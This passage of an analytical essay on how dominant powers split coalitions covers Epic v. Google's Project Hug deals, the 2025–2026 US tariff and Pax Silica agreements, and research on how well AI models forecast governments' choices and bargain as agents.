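In return, developers promised not to launch a game first or exclusively on a competing Android store, and not to offer a materially different version there, according to Donato's order, which cites trial testimony. McKeown's appeal ruling states that Google paid developers not to launch on any other Android store at all. Donato's version is probably more accurate, because his later injunction bans the narrower promises in almost the same words.

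Even those promises could do a lot of damage to a rival store. Activision could still have opened one, but it couldn't have offered anything there that wasn't also on the Play Store, which users already had on their phones. Few people would click through a dozen warnings to get a game they could download from the Play Store in seconds. Epic's economist, Douglas Bernheim, testified that the terms kept stores from differing significantly and discouraged developers from opening their own.

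Each developer gave up little by making the promise as long as no strong rival store existed. The promises hurt smaller developers outside the deals, who kept paying the fee and became less likely to get an alternative.

Google denied that it was buying exclusivity. A 2019 presentation listed stopping launches on other Android stores as a "non-goal", and an email about it said this was "not an exclusivity program". Lawrence Koh, who had run Google's games deals, testified that Google only wanted games to arrive on the Play Store at the same time and with the same quality as elsewhere. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Epic lawsuit claims Google paid Activision Blizzard $360 million*, Activision called Epic's allegations "nonsense" and said Google had never asked it not to compete.

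Other evidence, however, suggests that Google wanted to keep developers from building their own stores. According to one internal document, Google had "pulled all the stops" to get Riot to stop its "in-house app store effort". Kochikar also testified that Google hoped its offer would prevent Activision from launching a store. Google could have pursued this aim while leaving developers free to use other stores, by making it pointless for them to build their own.

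The written record is also incomplete. Donato found that Google had wilfully failed to preserve relevant employee chats. Hollister reports that Koh admitted discussing Project Hug in chats, though he said everything substantial was in documents. The official statements of purpose therefore deserve less weight than if the chats had survived.

### Were the developers really going to leave?

*Activision Blizzard’s “Project Boston” overview* (2023) describes two paths that the company said it was pursuing in parallel. One was a company-wide deal with Google, followed by one with Apple, and the other was its own mobile store, which would bypass the existing ones. According to Epic's complaint, Activision told Google in October 2019 that the choice depended on whether it could "find the right deal/solution with Google".

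*Activision Blizzard played two big companies against each other* (2023) recounts that Activision was also considering an offer from another large company, which it could accept only by turning Google down. Activision plainly gained from letting Google believe it had alternatives, but the store could still have been a real plan, just as Soviet trade talks with Germany in 1939 were both leverage against Britain and a real option.

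The evidence is mixed on whether Google's deals kept developers from launching their own stores. *Activision Blizzard was still “looking” at launching its own mobile store* (2023) reports that the company's finance chief said in a 2022 deposition that it was still considering one. It also mentions a document suggesting that the Google deal had led Activision to change its plans. Riot's finance chief denied that its deal was in exchange for not building a store.

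Epic had argued that some of the deals were automatically illegal because Google was paying competitors to stay out of the market. By the end of the trial, Hollister reports, it had dropped that argument for Riot and for Supercell, another game developer, and kept it only for Activision.

The evidence is clearer that Google's payments to phone makers blocked a particular store. Google shared revenue with manufacturers and paid the highest rate on phones with no other app store. OnePlus wanted to install Epic's store on its phones and asked for an exception. Google refused, and OnePlus left Epic's store off nearly all its phones outside India to keep the payments.

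Project Hug probably didn't stop any store that was about to open. Installation warnings and the Play Store's place on the home screen were already major obstacles, and even Amazon's store had failed to attract enough apps and users. Epic kept one of the world's most popular games off the Play Store for almost two years, then gave up. But Epic did this mostly alone, and many more users might have put up with the warnings if Activision and Riot had also kept their best games off the Play Store. Google's payments made that combination much less likely, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

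### The verdict and the injunction

Developers, consumers and state attorneys general had also sued Google. Between April and November 2023, every plaintiff except Epic settled, and the states' settlement included $700 million. A single plaintiff can continue a lawsuit, whereas the last member of a coalition in a war might be too weak to keep fighting. Epic went to trial alone, and Donato refused to let the states' milder terms limit what he could order.

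On 11 December 2023 the jury found unanimously for Epic, deciding that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in Android app distribution and in-app billing, and that the Project Hug agreements were unreasonable restraints of trade. Donato issued an injunction covering the United States in October 2024, and the appeal court upheld both the verdict and the injunction on 31 July 2025.

| Google's method | What the court did |
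|---|---|
| Paying developers to launch first or only on the Play Store | Banned until November 2027 |
| Paying phone makers to leave out rival stores | Banned until November 2027 |
| Sharing Play Store revenue with actual or likely rival stores | Banned until November 2027 |
| Refusing to carry rival stores inside the Play Store | Treated as lawful in itself, but ordered Google to carry them for three years |

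The court ordered Google to carry rival stores and give them access to its catalogue of apps, because banning the payments would not have undone their effects. By then the Play Store already had the users and developers that a new store would have lacked.

### Epic's own separate deal

In late 2025 Epic and Google proposed a settlement that would have spared Google from having to carry rival stores in the United States. The two companies had also agreed to an $800 million commercial partnership, which came to light at a hearing in January 2026. Stash's *Epic v. Google* (2026), a page from a company that sells services to developers, reports that Judge Donato treated this as a possible quid pro quo and asked whether the settlement served the public or only the two companies. The Federal Trade Commission, an American competition authority, also objected.

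The partnership may have made commercial sense by itself. For other developers, though, it looked much like a separate peace, because Epic, the one company that had fought to the end, stood to gain from a deal that would take away some of the protection the injunction gave them. Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, had testified at trial that the dispute was "existential to all games", Fortune (2023) reported.

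Epic and Google could not change the injunction without Donato's approval. Nancy Rose, an economist who advised the court, thought the settlement was unlikely to help rival stores overcome their disadvantage in time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026). The companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026, shortly before they were due to defend it in court.

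The original injunction therefore applied. Google agreed to carry rival stores in the American Play Store from 22 July and to share its catalogue with them, though developers can opt out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). It charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. In August Donato gave Google a week to remove extra steps and warning screens that were discouraging people from installing these stores (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*).

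Rival stores had begun to appear in the Play Store by 1 October (Liu and Gedlu 2026, *Challengers Approach*). It is too early to know whether any of them will attract enough users to matter. The technology writer John Gruber guessed that all the big app developers would opt out, except perhaps game makers (quoted in Tsai). If he is right, the new stores will lack many of the apps people want most.

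### What a court can and cannot prevent

Competition law was slow to affect Google's deals. Activision's three-year agreement had expired before the trial began, and the ban on payments to developers remained on hold during the appeal. The law also restricts some companies more than others. Donato wrote that some of the banned conduct might be legitimate for a company without monopoly power. Apple didn't allow rival stores, so it had no need to pay developers to avoid them, and it largely won the separate case that Epic brought against it.

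Even so, the court did things that nobody could do for a coalition of states. It made Google hand over its private estimates and contracts, banned the payments, and prevented the last plaintiff from quietly trading away a remedy that protected others. No court could have forbidden Napoleon to offer Hanover to Prussia, or made Germany reveal its secret protocol with the Soviet Union before the invasion of Poland.

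Courts can also help a dominant power split a coalition by making its promises enforceable. Activision could rely on Google's promise to pay for three years because it could have sued if the money had stopped, whereas Stalin had no court to turn to when Hitler broke their pact.

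## United States deals over tariffs and AI supply chains, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, many governments have made trade deals with Washington, first to lower American tariffs and then to secure a place in American AI supply chains. They did so even though no court could enforce the deals either. The United States is the divider in this case, and the members of the potential coalition are trading partners that could have bargained or retaliated together. Many of them also depend on the United States for computer chips, AI models or military protection.

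### The tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced a tariff of at least 10% on goods from almost every country, with higher rates for dozens of them. Officials calculated the higher rates from trade figures alone, dividing the American goods deficit with each country by American imports from it and roughly halving the result. The deficit with Japan was about $68 billion and imports were about $148 billion, which gives 46%, so Japan's rate was 24%. The United States had no goods deficit with Britain, which got the minimum of 10%.

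The order that set these rates also gave governments a reason to make separate deals. It let the president raise tariffs on a country that retaliated and lower them for one that changed its trade practices and moved closer to the United States on economic and security matters. On 9 April, after investors sold American government bonds heavily, Trump cut the higher rates to 10% for 90 days so that governments could negotiate. He excluded China, which had retaliated.

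| Partner | Rate announced in April 2025 | Rate agreed | Date of deal | Main offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10% | 10% | 8 May | Easier access for American beef and ethanol |
| Japan | 24% | 15% | 22 July | $550 billion of investment |
| EU | 20% | 15% | 27 July | $600 billion of investment and $750 billion of energy purchases |
| South Korea | 25% | 15% | 30 July | $350 billion of investment |

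Britain also got a 10% tariff on its first 100,000 cars a year, while other countries' cars faced an extra 25%. Japan, the EU and South Korea later got 15% on cars.

In the tariff deals, most of the payment went from the partners to the United States, whereas Napoleon had offered Prussia land and Google had offered Activision money. The United States first made its partners worse off, then charged them for partial relief. This is the cheapest way to divide a coalition, because a threat can lower a member's reservation price below zero, so that the member pays to settle.

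The investment figures overstate what the partners paid. Japan said most of its $550 billion would be loans and guarantees. The European Commission, which negotiates trade deals for the EU, cannot order private companies to invest in America. South Korea later split its pledge into $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion in cash, with the cash limited to $20 billion a year.

### Why the partners did not retaliate together

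Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, while Japan and South Korea each sent about a fifth, as did the EU, counting only exports outside the bloc. A long trade war would therefore have hurt Canada much more than the countries it needed as partners. Britain, with the lowest tariff rate, had little reason to join a fight over other countries' higher tariffs.

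Several of these governments also relied on American protection. Japan and South Korea host large American forces, and in 2025 European governments badly wanted the United States to keep supporting Ukraine. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, defended the July deal partly by saying it concerned security and Ukraine as well as trade. A country in this position has to consider how Washington might respond outside trade, where the country could lose much more.

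Trump also gave countries reason to fear resisting his tariffs. On 27 March 2025, before the main announcement, he threatened the EU and Canada with much larger tariffs if they worked together to harm the American economy. Canada had retaliated against earlier tariffs and Mexico had not. On 1 August Trump raised the rate on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and the White House gave Canada's retaliation as one reason. He gave Mexico another 90 days to negotiate at its existing rate. A month later Canada dropped most of its retaliatory tariffs.

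An early deal could also give a country an advantage over its competitors. South Korean cars used to enter the United States duty-free, while Japanese cars paid 2.5%. From mid-September 2025 Japanese cars paid 15%, but South Korean cars still paid 25% because Seoul and Washington had not settled the details of their deal. Japan's deal therefore had an externality, since it left South Korean cars at a disadvantage of ten percentage points. Seoul and Washington settled the details in November, and the United States cut the rate to 15% from the start of that month.

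An example with invented figures shows how these pressures combine. Suppose two exporters face the same tariff. If both retaliate, Washington backs down and each loses 3. If only one retaliates, it loses 15, because its tariff rises and its customers switch to the other exporter. An exporter that settles loses 6 if the other also settles and 4 if the other retaliates. If p is the chance that the other retaliates, an exporter expects to lose 15 − 12p by retaliating and 6 − 2p by settling. Both would lose least by retaliating together, but retaliating is the better choice for each only if it is more than 90% sure that the other will too.

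The EU's 27 members share one trade policy, so Washington could not make a separate tariff deal with Germany or Ireland. But the shared policy did not make the members willing to retaliate. The EU had prepared a list of €93 billion of American goods to target, yet it suspended the list and accepted the same 15% tariff as Japan and South Korea. Its governments disagreed about how much risk to take, and they shared a worry about Ukraine.

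The tariffs were also costly for the United States. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research organisation, estimated in January 2026 that foreign exporters had borne only about 4% of the cost, while American importers and consumers had paid the rest. Exporters still lost sales, so their governments had good reason to seek lower rates. But the estimate suggests that those governments would have had more bargaining power as a united group than they used separately.

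### How China answered

China matched the American increases within days. By mid-April the United States had imposed tariffs of 145% on most Chinese goods, and China had imposed 125% on American ones. China also began requiring export licences for seven rare earth metals and for magnets made from them, which car makers and arms manufacturers in many countries could not easily buy elsewhere. In May the two governments cut the new tariffs to 30% on Chinese goods and 10% on American ones. After a second confrontation over rare earths in October, they agreed to a one-year truce.

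China sent only about 15% of its exports to the United States and did not rely on American troops. It also controlled something American companies needed immediately. Few other countries had all three advantages, so China's success does not show that Japan or Canada could have done the same alone. A group of countries could have combined some of these advantages, since Europe makes the machines used to produce advanced chips and Japan makes many of the chemicals.

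### Did Washington mean to divide them?

The threat of 27 March is the best evidence of intent, because Trump explicitly tried to stop the EU and Canada from acting together. The order of 2 April also punished retaliation and rewarded alignment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly advised other governments not to retaliate.

Much else looks unplanned. Crawford advises a divider to spare some countries in order to isolate others, but Trump imposed tariffs on nearly everyone on the same day, which gave them a shared grievance. The tariff formula used only trade figures, so it did not account for what each government would accept. Bessent said in April that the United States could make deals with its allies and then approach China with them as a group, so he was thinking of building a coalition as well as preventing one. Washington clearly meant to discourage joint retaliation, but the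 wider division among its allies was probably a by-product of seeking concessions from each of them.

### Carney's argument and what followed

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that countries that negotiate alone with a hegemon do so from weakness, accept what it offers and "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He wanted middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems, including a link between the EU and the trans-Pacific trade bloc, and buyers' clubs for critical minerals. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between hegemons and the largest cloud companies.

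Canada had itself made a separate deal with China four days earlier. It agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola. The deal reduced Canada's dependence on the United States, but Carney had negotiated it alone with another very large power. Trump soon threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a trade agreement with China.

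European governments came closer to what Carney wanted that same week because Trump had threatened some of them. On 17 January he announced tariffs on eight European countries that opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. The EU discussed using its €93 billion list, and the European Parliament suspended work on the tariff deal. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January after talks with NATO's secretary-general. Share prices had also fallen, so European unity may not have been the main reason he withdrew it, but the episode fits Crawford's argument that threats push members together. This time territory was at stake, and Trump threatened only some EU members, though the EU had to respond as one.

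Middle powers then mostly looked for other customers. The EU concluded trade talks with India a week after Carney's speech, and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, visited Beijing. Such agreements make a country less dependent on the United States, so it can hold out for better terms in later bargaining, but they do not oblige anyone to retaliate when a partner comes under pressure.

### The Supreme Court takes away a tool

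On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that the emergency-powers law used to impose the country-by-country tariffs does not authorise tariffs. The tariffs on cars, steel and aluminium survived because they were imposed under a different law.

Trump immediately used a third law to impose a 10% surcharge on most imports, and said he would raise it to 15%, the legal maximum. This law generally requires equal treatment of countries and limits the surcharge to 150 days, ending in late July 2026, unless Congress extends it. The president can no longer use emergency powers to change one country's rate overnight. To put lasting tariffs on a particular country, he now has to use laws that require an investigation first.

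The ruling made the partners' deals look worse. They had made concessions to reduce tariffs that the president had no power to impose, and Britain's 10% rate was no longer an advantage because others now paid the same. The European Parliament again postponed its vote on the EU's side of the deal. Even so, none of the four partners in the table renounced its deal in the following weeks. Japan, South Korea and the EU still wanted the lower car tariffs, which the ruling did not affect, and Trump warned that countries trying to escape their commitments would face higher tariffs under other laws.

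The court limited the president's power to offer different terms to different foreign governments. Although this was not its aim, the ruling gave those governments some of the protection that competition law gave game developers.

### Pax Silica

The United States could offer other countries AI as well as relief from tariffs. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure the supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips, data centres and models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration first. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) followed in January 2026, and India in February.

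Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, linked it to tariffs in a talk published as Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). He called tariff policy "probably our biggest source of leverage" and said the trade renegotiations had opened discussions about giving partners preferential access to markets. The Supreme Court weakened that leverage three weeks later, but Pax Silica kept growing. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten partners that joined at a summit in June, including the EU, Germany, the Netherlands, Argentina, Chile and Kazakhstan.

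The *Pax Silica Declaration* is not binding. Its signatories say they will try to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, reduce excessive dependence on unreliable suppliers, and cooperate to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. They also promise to coordinate against dumping, or selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices.

The June summit also produced a broader document, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The United States and 34 others signed it. It supports light regulation, joint research, cross-border investment and wider access to computing power. It mentions both open and closed AI models favourably. Neither document forbids signatories from joining other organisations.

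Governments signed the Pax Silica declaration for different reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) mentions secure supply chains and new opportunities for European business. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), India cared more about AI than about semiconductors. Carnegie also sees Pax Silica as a way to promote American technology abroad. Helberg likewise told his audience that he wanted everyone to use the American stack.

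The group works mainly through separate agreements between Washington and each partner. Bean calls this a hub-and-spoke model in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* and thinks it lets the United States use each country's strengths. Helberg said in January that the United States was involved in everything, and that its partners wanted it to be. Separate agreements are practical, since Singapore's expertise in ports has little to do with Kazakhstan's minerals. But the partners mostly bargain with the United States rather than with one another, which is the position Carney warned about.

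So far the benefits have been modest. Bean, who supports the initiative, finds few concrete results and says it will lose relevance without real projects. Tanner and colleagues describe a first funding round of three agreements, each worth $1 million to $50 million, for a system to track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting in Panama. Critics also object that Canada and Mexico are missing from the initiative.

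### Chips as a side payment

Access to advanced chips is the most valuable thing the United States can offer. Most of the best AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the US government decides which countries can buy them. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a Biden-era rule that would have capped exports to most countries, and began negotiating with individual governments instead.

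The Gulf states gained the most from this change. During Trump's visit that month, the United States and the UAE announced a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and a preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. The UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each if they met security and reporting requirements.

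G42 once had close ties to Chinese companies. Under American pressure, it sold its Chinese investments and removed equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. This was a clear case of a side payment moving a member away from a rival, though the member was a company and the payment came partly from another company.

Chips work well as side payments because Washington can approve their sale in batches, much as Britain paid its allies monthly. A buyer that changes sides loses later deliveries and soon falls behind, as newer chips outperform the ones it already has.

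The same control makes the American promise of access harder to trust. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan had to delay its first national supercomputer while it waited for an American export licence. Access to AI models can stop even faster, and in the summer of 2026 the United States briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Helberg defended the curbs as protecting infrastructure, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep the AI lead* (2026). The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) records that at the June summit he had spoken of releasing the most advanced models carefully, to protect friends and partners from attack. The security reason may have been sound, but partners that had just been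 promised access to the full stack learned that Washington could suspend part of it without asking them.

### China's rival organisation

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, three weeks after the American summit. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and others. Seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

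| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | United States | China |
| Started | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Form | Non-binding declaration and separate agreements | Intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai |
| Members | 25 signatories by October 2026 | 36 signatories by the end of July 2026 |
| Main attraction | Advanced chips, investment and American models | Cheap open models and a voice in setting rules |
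| Only known country in both | Kazakhstan | Kazakhstan |

Each government describes its own group as a defence against domination. Helberg said that opponents were using supply chains for coercion and that dependence had become "a leash", but he also insisted that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy" but a strategy for the American economy. From Washington's point of view, then, Pax Silica is itself a coalition against a power that controls too much of the world's mineral processing. China's conduct over rare earths gives this view considerable support.

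Beijing presents WAICO as an open body for countries that have little say in AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it independent and says it follows the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). President Xi Jinping has promoted China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as an alternative to American control. According to a commentary summarised by Caixin Global, his call for an order that no country dominates is also China's bid to lead.

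Neither account is false, but both leave out what the leader gains. American companies would sell more if everyone used the American AI stack, and China would gain influence over standards from an organisation based in Shanghai. The countries that the United States and China court can see this too, much as Tlaxcala could see that the Spaniards and the Mexica each warned it about the other.

### The draft letter

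On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported on an undated draft letter from the State Department to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The letter called Pax Silica a commitment rather than a subscription, and said that members could not combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It added that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that countries could not have it both ways.

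Reuters counted 35 addressees, but the statement's 35 signatories include the United States, so the letter could have gone to at most 34 other governments. The letter would have applied the conditions of Pax Silica even to countries that had signed only the looser statement.

The draft departed from what partners had heard before. In January a journalist asked Helberg whether countries on good terms with China, including Kazakhstan, were too much "on the fence" to join. He answered "probably not", and said that the United States had to meet people where they were and that minerals were much less sensitive than chip manufacturing. According to the commentary summarised by Caixin Global, the administration told Singapore in May that joining would not require it to choose between the United States and China.

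Washington seems never to have sent the letter. A week after the leak, *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (The Times of Central Asia, 2026) noted that the State Department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026) said on 9 November that the letter had still not been sent and that its wording might change. The Caixin Global summary says that Singapore received the letter in August, but it gives no details, and its opening lines refer only to reports of a warning. Most likely, the commentary treated the leaked draft as a letter already delivered.

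Even unsent, the letter could work as a threat, because governments learned what Washington was considering and Washington did not have to expel anyone. Kazakhstan was the only known member of both groups, so the main audience was probably other Pax Silica members that might have been thinking about joining WAICO. By late October, no other Pax Silica signatory had joined WAICO, according to RUSI. The warning may have worked, but many signatories, such as Japan and Israel, were unlikely to join a Chinese-led organisation anyway.

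### How Kazakhstan and others responded

Kazakhstan said nothing in public and kept working with both sides. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reports that four days after the leak, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for scientific research. In October, Kazakhstan's national telecoms company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia. The wider project is supposed to include 100,000 advanced chips and attract $10 billion.

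Kazakhstan's position is unusually strong. The Times of Central Asia reports that the country mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. Kazakhstan also produces several metals that electronics and aerospace companies need, and plans to produce gallium, which is used in some chips. The threat to expel it from Pax Silica is less believable because the United States would lose influence over a supplier it had recruited for these resources.

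But Kazakhstan depends on the United States for its most important equipment. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and RUSI notes that the country's two main Kazakh-language models are built on models published by the American company Meta. Another national model came from a partnership with the Chinese company 01.AI. Alekeyev argues that the government gives each power a different role, offering Washington a place to promote its rules for AI and Beijing a presence in Kazakh institutions. The government can probably keep this up as long as neither power insists that it choose.

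Uzbekistan, a WAICO member that also wants closer cooperation with Washington, was more open about its interests. Bobur Khodjaev, a presidential aide, said that American companies offered the most advanced chips and models while China offered much cheaper open ones, and that Uzbekistan wanted access to both. In late November, The Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) described Malaysia as determined to stay neutral. China's embassy in Washington said politicising technology would only hold back AI.

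### Do two bidders help the countries they court?

A country courted by both the United States and China should be able to bargain for better terms, as Activision did with Google, but only if it can refuse one of them or keep dealing with both.

Suppose American technology is worth 10 to a country and Chinese technology is worth 6. Together they are worth 13, since they partly duplicate each other. If the country has to choose, it takes the American offer and gets 3 less than if it could join both groups. If China then raises its offer to 12, Washington has to offer slightly more than 12. The competition helps the country, but it still gets less than 13. It gains from having to choose only if the losing bidder is willing to go above 13.

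A country with scarce minerals or an important port might attract such bids, but a poorer country with little that either power needs probably would not, and it would only lose from being told to choose. The draft letter would therefore have affected its recipients very differently, even though it set the same terms for all of them.

The United States and China also differ in what they can take back. Washington can stop future chip sales and suspend access to models that run on American companies' computers. China cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so other countries don't have to trust China to keep this part of its offer. Caixin Global's summary argues that a split between the two camps could last in chips but not in models, because chips can be counted and stopped at a border. China can still withhold its newer models, and Reuters reported in August that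 Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its best ones.

Competition between the two powers may help individual countries while making it harder for them to act together. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers could gain bargaining power by combining the parts of the supply chain that each controls. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. Germany and South Korea purify much of the silicon that China uses. A group that controlled several of these parts could resist pressure from either side, and Carney's proposals rest on similar reasoning.

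All three countries have already joined Pax Silica, and each deals with Washington separately. According to the commentary in Caixin Global, Europe is giving up the power it gets from ASML for almost nothing. That may be too harsh, since the declaration is not binding and Europe could still use that power later.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has members in both camps. Singapore helped found Pax Silica, the American group, while Indonesia and Laos helped found WAICO, the Chinese one, and Vietnam and Brunei joined WAICO two weeks later. This weakens Liu's suggestion that ASEAN may be an example of balance because it unites its members around staying out of both camps. South America has split in a similar way, with Argentina and Chile in Pax Silica and Brazil and Venezuela in WAICO. Neither power needed to intend these splits, because each government took the offer that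 suited it best. Neighbouring governments now have different suppliers to protect.

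## How well AI can model and bargain with each party

The American tariff formula of April 2025 didn't account for what each government would accept. An AI system might estimate what each would accept and then do some of the bargaining. Researchers have tested both abilities, but mostly separately, and with students, office workers or other AI models standing in for governments.

### Forecasts for the CIA

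Computer forecasts of political decisions are much older than chatbots. From the 1980s the CIA used a model by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who defends its record in *Judging Judgment* (2010). An analyst lists everyone with a say in a decision. Country experts then estimate what each person wants, how much influence they have and how much attention they give the issue. The model calculates who would gain by pressing whom to change position, simulates several rounds of this bargaining, and forecasts the group's decision.

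A weighted average with invented figures shows why attention matters. Suppose a government is deciding how far to accommodate a rival power, on a scale from 0 to 100. The foreign ministry wants 20 and has 60% of the influence, while the trade ministry wants 80 and has 40%. Weighting their positions by influence gives 44. But if the trade ministry gives the issue 90% of its attention and the foreign ministry only 30%, weighting by both influence and attention gives 60.

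Many of the CIA's questions were ones a divider might ask, such as how far Mozambique would accommodate the West, what the Philippines would do about American bases, and what policy Egypt would adopt towards Israel. Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, reported that the model was accurate 90% of the time. *The New Nostradamus* quotes him as saying that the agency tested the model on scores of issues before knowing the outcomes.

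The 90% figure overstates how much the model added, because the experts who supplied its data also got the direction right about 90% of the time. The model was more precise. By Feder's count, as Bueno de Mesquita reports it, the model got the outcome exactly right in about 60% of cases, twice as often as the experts. When the model and the experts disagreed, the model was right.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert forecasts, objected that a high success rate means little unless the questions are hard, since anyone can predict that it won't rain in Phoenix. Bueno de Mesquita replied with a list of the questions, and many of them look hard. Tetlock also pointed out that individual experts are easy to beat, and that averaging their opinions is often enough to do so. Feder's figures don't settle this objection, because they don't compare the model with an average of the experts'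 opinions.

Bueno de Mesquita therefore ran a test of his own. Using only data from 1980, he predicted how democratic about 100 countries would be in each year up to 2008. His model was less accurate than assuming that nothing would change in the 1980s, but more accurate after 1990. However, he designed the test knowing how the Cold War had ended, and one of the model's four variables relied on a theory he published in 2009.

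Tests on European Union decisions gave mixed results. He concedes that rival models did better in a 2006 comparison, but *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011) reports that his newer model beat its competitors in most tests. The method probably improves on an expert's unaided judgement. But all its information about the participants comes from experts, so a divider that misunderstands a government will get a precise forecast based on that misunderstanding.

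### Simulated leaders and votes

Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can draw on far more text than a panel of experts could read. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the CIA had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The chatbot helps with the profiles that analysts compile from secret intelligence and public sources, according to the report, reprinted in The Star as *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025).

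Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had built the tool. The CIA evidently finds simulated leaders useful, but outsiders can't tell how accurate they are. The report gives no figure for how often the virtual leaders answer as the real ones would, and GZERO Media notes that the CIA gave no other details, such as the technology behind the tool. Mulchandani had earlier advised treating such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", according to Fortune (2024), because they can be insightful but are also biased and make things up.

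*Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) describes a more open attempt. It gives language models a separate database of tweets from each member's official account, and argues that the result qualifies as a "digital twin", an up-to-date virtual copy. Tweets are a good record of what politicians want the public to hear, but a divider would also need to know what they would accept in private, which they have good reason not to post.

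Votes are easier to score. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, had several models read draft UN Security Council resolutions from 1994 to 2024 and vote as a particular country. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.823, which is the average of its success rates for votes in favour, votes against and abstentions. Ordinary accuracy would be a poor measure, because a model that always voted in favour would be right almost 98% of the time.

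GPT-4o was weaker at predicting whether the Council as a whole would adopt a draft, with a score of 0.677. When asked to identify which country had co-written a draft with another, it chose correctly 73% of the time from two candidates and 46% from five, compared with 50% and 20% for guessing.

These scores call for some caution. Only 16 of the 17,430 votes were against, so a third of the main score depends on those 16 cases. GPT-4o's training data may also have covered many of the votes, since the UN publishes them. Diplomats have usually finished bargaining by the time the Council votes, so predicting Egypt's vote doesn't necessarily show that a model can identify what would have changed it.

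In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on crises that were still unfolding. American students had played governments and other organisations in four exercises: a Middle East crisis, a confrontation over Taiwan, the dispute over Greenland and the Arctic, and a wildfire in the United States. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, received the same briefings and chose from the same lists of actions.

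In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, depending on the model. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. That was hardly better than random guessing, which would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time because each choice had three to six options.

The comparison may understate the models' ability to predict, because Solopova and colleagues had them make their own choices rather than predict the students' choices. The students also weren't heads of government. But the models' explanations were mostly about stability, coordination and reducing risk, with little adversarial reasoning, and the models agreed with the students most in the wildfire exercise and least in the Arctic one. This suggests that a divider using such a model to predict a rival's next move may expect the rival to be more reasonable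 than it is.

### A market run by AI agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over real goods. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and at what prices. AI agents then spent a week advertising the goods, haggling and closing deals without consulting the people they represented.

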